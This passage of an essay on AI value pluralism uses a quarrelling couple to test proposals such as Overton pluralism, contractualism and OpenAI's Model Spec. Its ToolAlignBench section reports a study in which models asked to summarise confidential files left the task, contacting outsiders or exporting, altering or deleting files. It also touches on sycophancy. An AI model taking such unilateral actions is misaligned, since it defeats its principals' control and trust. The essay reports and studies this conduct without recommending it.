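Distributional pluralism would be a strange way to give marriage advice. If a system gave one answer 80 per cent of the time and the opposite answer 20 per cent of the time, Ana and Ben could ask it the same question separately and get opposite answers $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ per cent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for jobs such as simulating a survey, where the researcher wants to know the spread of opinion.

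Overton pluralism suits advice better. Ana could read the case for Ben's view without having to hear it from Ben or being told which view to hold. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer qualifies if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it. One way to apply this is to survey people and set a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 10 per cent and 8 per cent of Ana's compatriots approved of open marriage, the reply would leave out Ben's view, though a reply in another country might include it. Carl's view that nobody should have an open marriage would probably qualify in both countries.

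They also worry that the system could give weak and strong answers equal prominence, and suggest reporting how much support each has. That helps if support means evidence, but if it means the number of people who agree, telling Ana that 90 per cent share her view puts pressure on Ben without giving him a reason to agree.

Steerable pluralism has the opposite weakness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalising a model to one user's values as a form of steerable pluralism. If Ana and Ben each had an assistant steered to their own values, it would help them well, but each might hear little besides their own opinion. This is close to the sycophancy that makes people less willing to repair a quarrel.

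Researchers have started to build and test such systems. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design in which several models, each trained for a particular community, gave answers that another model merged. The paper's own method trains one small model to give several perspectives, which should take less computation. With either design, including a view is easier than stating it as its holders would. For example, a reply could mention exclusivity in relationships but make it sound like a habit that most people grow out of.

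*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests whether models that adopt an organisation's policy follow its way of deciding or only reproduce its decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed the process made about equally accurate decisions. Similarly, in a marriage, an assistant might correctly predict that Ana will object to Ben's dinners but wrongly assume that her reason is fear of losing him. If Ben then guaranteed that he would never leave, the assistant would wrongly expect her to stop objecting.

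### An adviser and a mediator

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles instead of anyone's preferences, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. A rater who judges which of two replies is less harmful is applying a standard of harmlessness, and may have no personal use for either reply.

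For a general-purpose AI assistant, they suggest starting from what we expect of a good human assistant. Good assistants don't presume to know exactly what someone values. When a choice is hard, they help the person make a better-informed decision and don't pretend to know which option is best. They let the person's values change without manipulating them. They also respect other people, so they might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and might refuse to help.

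Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that helping one person is relatively clear, but that helping several people with conflicting values is "far less obvious". Human professions deal with part of this difficulty by separating the roles. A solicitor who acts for one spouse isn't being unfair to the other, provided both know whose solicitor she is. Applied to Ana and Ben, the same approach might look like this:

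| | Adviser to Ana | Mediator for both |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants a letter asking Ben to stop seeing his friend | Writes it, as persuasively as honesty allows | Helps her put the request to Ben, and helps him reply |
| Ana says she may leave | Keeps this private and helps her think about it | Follows a rule about secrets that both accepted at the start |
| Ana asks who is right | Discusses the arguments and says what it can't know about Ben | Corrects factual errors on either side but doesn't pick a winner |
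| It has done well if | Ana knows the relevant facts and acts on what she values | Each understands the other, and both accept whatever they agree |

Neither role requires the AI to decide whether exclusivity matters more than freedom. But which role it has must be clear to the AI and to both Ana and Ben. Suppose they share an account, and Ben confides that he has already slept with his friend. The next day Ana asks the same assistant whether she can trust him. It can't advise her properly without betraying Ben's confidence, and a human solicitor in that position would have to stop acting for one of them.

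People who disagree could each have their own assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that failing to agree on a shared system is no great loss, as long as each separate system does little harm to anyone else. In a marriage, however, everything Ana's assistant writes well makes things harder for Ben. If they both have assistants, they might only quarrel with better arguments.

People also disagree about the roles, so a dispute about marriage can become a dispute about marriage counselling. In Carl's church, a good counsellor would remind Ben of his vows. Another counsellor might think her job was to help each spouse work out what they want, even if that ended the marriage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This seems right about honesty and confidentiality, which Ana, Ben and Carl would probably all want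 from a mediator. It's less convincing about whether a mediator should try to save the marriage.

An AI may also abandon the role people give it. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told language models to summarise and log a company's confidential documents, half of which contained evidence of wrongdoing. They counted a run as a departure from the job if the model contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists, or took actions like exporting, altering or deleting files. Four open-source models with ordinary safety training departed from the job in 43 to 48 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

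The models were small and the documents were invented, and evidence of fraud is a better reason than most for a model to leave its role. Keluskar and colleagues want organisations to be able to predict what a model will do, but they don't claim that the models should have stayed quiet. A couple also needs to be able to predict what a model will do. If Ben says something in mediation that the model was trained to treat as a danger sign, both partners should already know whether the model will tell anybody.

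### What would both of them accept?

Contractualism is the idea that people with different values should live by terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply it to AI. On their account, an agreement must leave everyone better off than their best alternative to it. One way to choose among such agreements is to multiply the gains:

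$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what person $i$ gains from arrangement $x$ compared with having no deal. The ideal arrangement has the largest product of these gains.

Take the ratings Ana and Ben gave earlier. Ana rates an exclusive marriage 1, separation 0.5 and an open marriage 0, while Ben rates them 0, 0 and 1. Suppose they will separate if they can't agree. An exclusive marriage gives Ana a gain of 0.5 but gives Ben nothing, so the product is zero. An open marriage leaves Ana worse off than separation, so she wouldn't sign. Only a lottery between the two marriages can benefit both. If $p$ is the chance of an exclusive marriage and $s$ is Ana's rating of separation, the product is

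$$(p - s)(1 - p)$$

and it is largest when $p = (1+s)/2$. With $s = 0.5$, they should have a 75 per cent chance of an exclusive marriage. Each then gains 0.25, and the product is about 0.06.

Neither of them would feel bound by a lottery. But an AI using this method can also score higher by finding arrangements that weren't on the list. Ana wouldn't mind Ben dancing with other women if she were still the person he turned to first in a crisis. Perhaps he could have his Thursdays for dancing and close friendships, and bring his troubles to her. If Ana rated this 0.8 and Ben 0.4, their gains would be 0.3 and 0.4, and the product would be 0.12, about twice the lottery's. Those ratings are invented, and Ben might say that dancing was never the point. Still, looking for such an arrangement seems a better use of an AI than deciding between the two kinds of marriage they began with.

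The main weakness is that the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Ana has no income and dreads living alone, so she rates separation 0.1 instead of 0.5. The best lottery now gives her an exclusive marriage only 55 per cent of the time, though she cares about exclusivity as much as before. If Ben wouldn't really leave, failed talks would just continue the exclusive marriage they already have, so Ana can't gain from any deal and Ben gets nothing.

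Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. That would rule out a deal with a husband who had hidden the savings to stop his wife from leaving, but Ana may be poor without anyone having wronged her. They also mention a standard under which terms are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them. This would stop Ben from exploiting her poverty. But it would probably be reasonable for Ana to reject an open marriage and for Ben to reject an exclusive one, so the standard might leave them with only separation or something like the dancing.

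"Resource-rational" refers to the resources, such as time and effort, needed to reach agreements. A town can't negotiate every party with every neighbour, so it bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours have come to a New Year's party and want it to go on, the rule no longer reflects what they would agree to. Levine and colleagues want an AI to recognise such exceptions. Its methods would range from applying a rule, through simulating a negotiation, to bringing the people together. It should pick the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the resources used.

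They tested part of this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach her. In half the cases the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most. Models that applied rules wrote little and did badly on the hard cases. Models that first chose a method were usually accurate and wrote less than the negotiating models but more than the rule-applying ones.

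Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and the correct answers themselves. Every hard case had an outcome that benefited everyone, so the test shows that models can find an agreement that following a rule would miss, but there may be no such agreement between Ana and Ben.

A simulated negotiation also isn't consent. By the proposal's reasoning, simulation makes sense when asking people is difficult or impossible. Asking Ana takes a minute, and a wrong guess could damage her marriage. If the simulated Ana accepts the dancing, the AI can then suggest it to Ana herself.

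### A quilt of communities

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider disagreement across a society rather than between two people. They think much work on AI safety rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They reject it, and compare the choice to one in geometry, where assuming that parallel lines never meet gives the geometry of a flat surface, and dropping that assumption gives other geometries that are just as consistent.

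As evidence, they note that many moral disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. They add that people follow much of their culture without knowing why it works, so people can't easily tell which of their rules matter and which are arbitrary.

This doesn't show that convergence would fail, because nobody has observed people under ideal conditions. The comparison with geometry may also mislead, since choosing an axiom can't settle whether people would converge. But a designer doesn't need to know whether they would, because she loses little by planning for lasting disagreement even if people later converge. A system designed for convergence that never comes may spend years overruling people because it treats their values as mistakes.

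Leibo and colleagues go further and don't assume that people will converge even on facts, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. This is harder to defend, since Nora was wrong to think her husband could block a divorce in England, whatever her neighbours would count as proof. But Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, so an assistant could still correct her under their approach.

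In their view, practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a divided society together, and people can use them without sharing values. They want AI systems to fit into these arrangements. Systems should respond to the setting they are used in, follow norms that communities help shape, keep adapting to feedback, and be accountable to several overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators. One company could supply a general model with basic safety limits, and others could adapt it. Carl's church might have an assistant that treats vows as binding, while Ben's friends might use one that doesn't.

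But Ana and Ben live in the same house. If she consults the church's assistant and he consults his friends', the boundary between two communities runs through their marriage. Leibo and colleagues expect disputes at such boundaries, such as a religious baker refusing to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and rely on institutions to keep them peaceful. For Ana and Ben, that means mediation, divorce law and perhaps a custom of waiting some months before doing anything final. These wouldn't settle which kind of marriage is right, but Ana and Ben would each know what the other can and can't do.

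### Who protects someone who wants to leave?

Ruth's husband still controls her money and reads her messages. If they belong to a community whose assistant teaches that wives should obey, nothing looks wrong from outside, because nobody is complaining. Leibo and colleagues point out that a society can function when many people only act as if they accept its rules. They list coercion among the things that keep a society stable, though they aren't recommending it. A design that aims mainly to prevent destabilising conflict could easily overlook a home where one person is too frightened to object.

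Their proposal does limit communities. Local norms must stay within the wider society's constraints, the company that supplies the model keeps its safety limits, and individual users have some authority of their own. None of these limits gives anyone a right to leave. Ruth's authority as a user might help her if she could switch to another assistant, but her husband would see that she had switched.

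To protect Ruth, the designers would have to put some things beyond a community's control. She would need a private way to ask questions, and the assistant couldn't report them to her husband or an elder. It would have to tell her the law on money and divorce, and where to find help, whatever her community had told it to say. Somebody outside the community would have to enforce these rules. Leibo and colleagues mention a precedent, though to make a different point. The American federal government enforced desegregation where local authorities resisted it.

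Helen, who chose her church at thirty and has the means to leave it, might find these protections insulting, but they would do her little harm. They could harm a strict community more, because belonging to it may feel different when every member can privately ask how to leave. The protections still seem justified for Ruth's sake, though they mean that some communities can't have exactly the assistant they want. Mia couldn't use them, because she is four and can't leave her family.

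### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to decide how their models should respond to people like Ana, Ben and Carl. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind them. Some rules are fixed, most of which forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, or to break the law. The others are defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for something else. A default about tone can shift with the context, but the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity can be changed only by an explicit instruction. In an earlier version, whose rules thezvi listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, users could override both "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

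OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business. By the same reasoning, the model should write Ana's letter and help Ben with his case without making her defend exclusivity or him defend freedom. If either of them asks who is right, the model should be objective unless they tell it to argue for one side.

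Third parties have a weaker position than users. OpenAI wants to prevent serious harm to users and others, but the model takes instructions only from OpenAI, developers who build on the model, and users. While Ana is the user, the rules protect Ben from serious harm but give him no say. If Ben typed in the same conversation, he would be a user too, and a ranking of OpenAI, developers and users wouldn't place either of them above the other. The model would need something like a mediator's rules.

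This structure already resembles two of the researchers' proposals. A user can steer the model towards a perspective, and a developer can adapt it for a community within limits set by OpenAI. Carl's church could therefore instruct a model to speak from the church's point of view. Whether Ruth could still get help from that model would depend on which rules the church couldn't switch off.

OpenAI also promises not to use its own background instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, and not to train models to increase revenue or to keep people online when that doesn't benefit them. If OpenAI keeps the second promise, an assistant has one less reason to encourage Ana to depend on it. Users can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps these promises.

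The people who write these rules are mostly employees. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour, but acknowledges that the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI says its models don't fully follow its published Spec. In its own tests, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. These figures cover the whole document, so a model could score 87 per cent and still take the user's side in most quarrels. Anthropic's assistant was much more sycophantic about relationships than in personal advice generally, so an overall score may well overstate how closely a model follows the Spec in the cases that matter to Ana and Ben.

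Anthropic also works from a written document it calls a constitution. According to Levine and colleagues, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the document, and engineers train it on the revisions. An AI model then judges further answers against the document, and the engineers use its judgements to train a reward model. An instruction to respect people's autonomy therefore affects Ana only as far as training has taught the model what respecting autonomy involves.

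### Is neutrality a liberal value?

Carl could object to nearly everything in these designs, because he doesn't think people may choose their own perspective on marriage. An assistant that presents exclusive and open marriage side by side and leaves the choice to the couple treats marriage as something couples design for themselves, which is Ben's view. Ana may feel the same discomfort as Carl, because she thinks a marriage without exclusivity lacks what makes it a marriage.

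Some people who propose these designs largely agree with him. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, though they think it can be fairer than giving a single answer. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always bring in assumptions from a particular moral tradition. OpenAI defends its rules by saying it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which are liberal values by any ordinary definition.

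An assistant can't be neutral in its effects. If it mentions open marriage to a million couples, some will try it, and if it never mentions it, some who would have been happier in one won't. It can still try to treat people alike, and a developer can measure whether it does. Suppose Ana asks how to keep her marriage exclusive and Ben asks how to open his. If the assistant suggests open marriage to Ana but doesn't tell Ben as readily that many people value exclusivity for its own sake, it is biased towards Ben's view, and the developer can correct that without deciding how anyone should live. Developers have reason to check for such bias, because Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier language models leaned towards the views of liberal, wealthy Americans.

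An even-handed assistant would still insist on some things, such as letting Ruth ask for help in private. Carl might accept this because his church is small, and he would want its members to have the same protection in a place where people found their marriages strange. But that reason would no longer apply if his church ran the country. A developer who protects Ruth is therefore acting on a moral view that some people reject, and would do better to defend it openly than to call it neutral.

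Refusing to discuss marriage wouldn't avoid the problem, since Ruth would then hear only her husband's account of it. Telling everyone to keep their vows wouldn't avoid it either, because the assistant would be taking Carl's side against Ben.

Ana can avoid part of the difficulty by telling the assistant to take exclusivity as given. But she has to know that she can do this, and Carl may fairly ask why his view of marriage needs a special instruction when something close to Ben's is the default.
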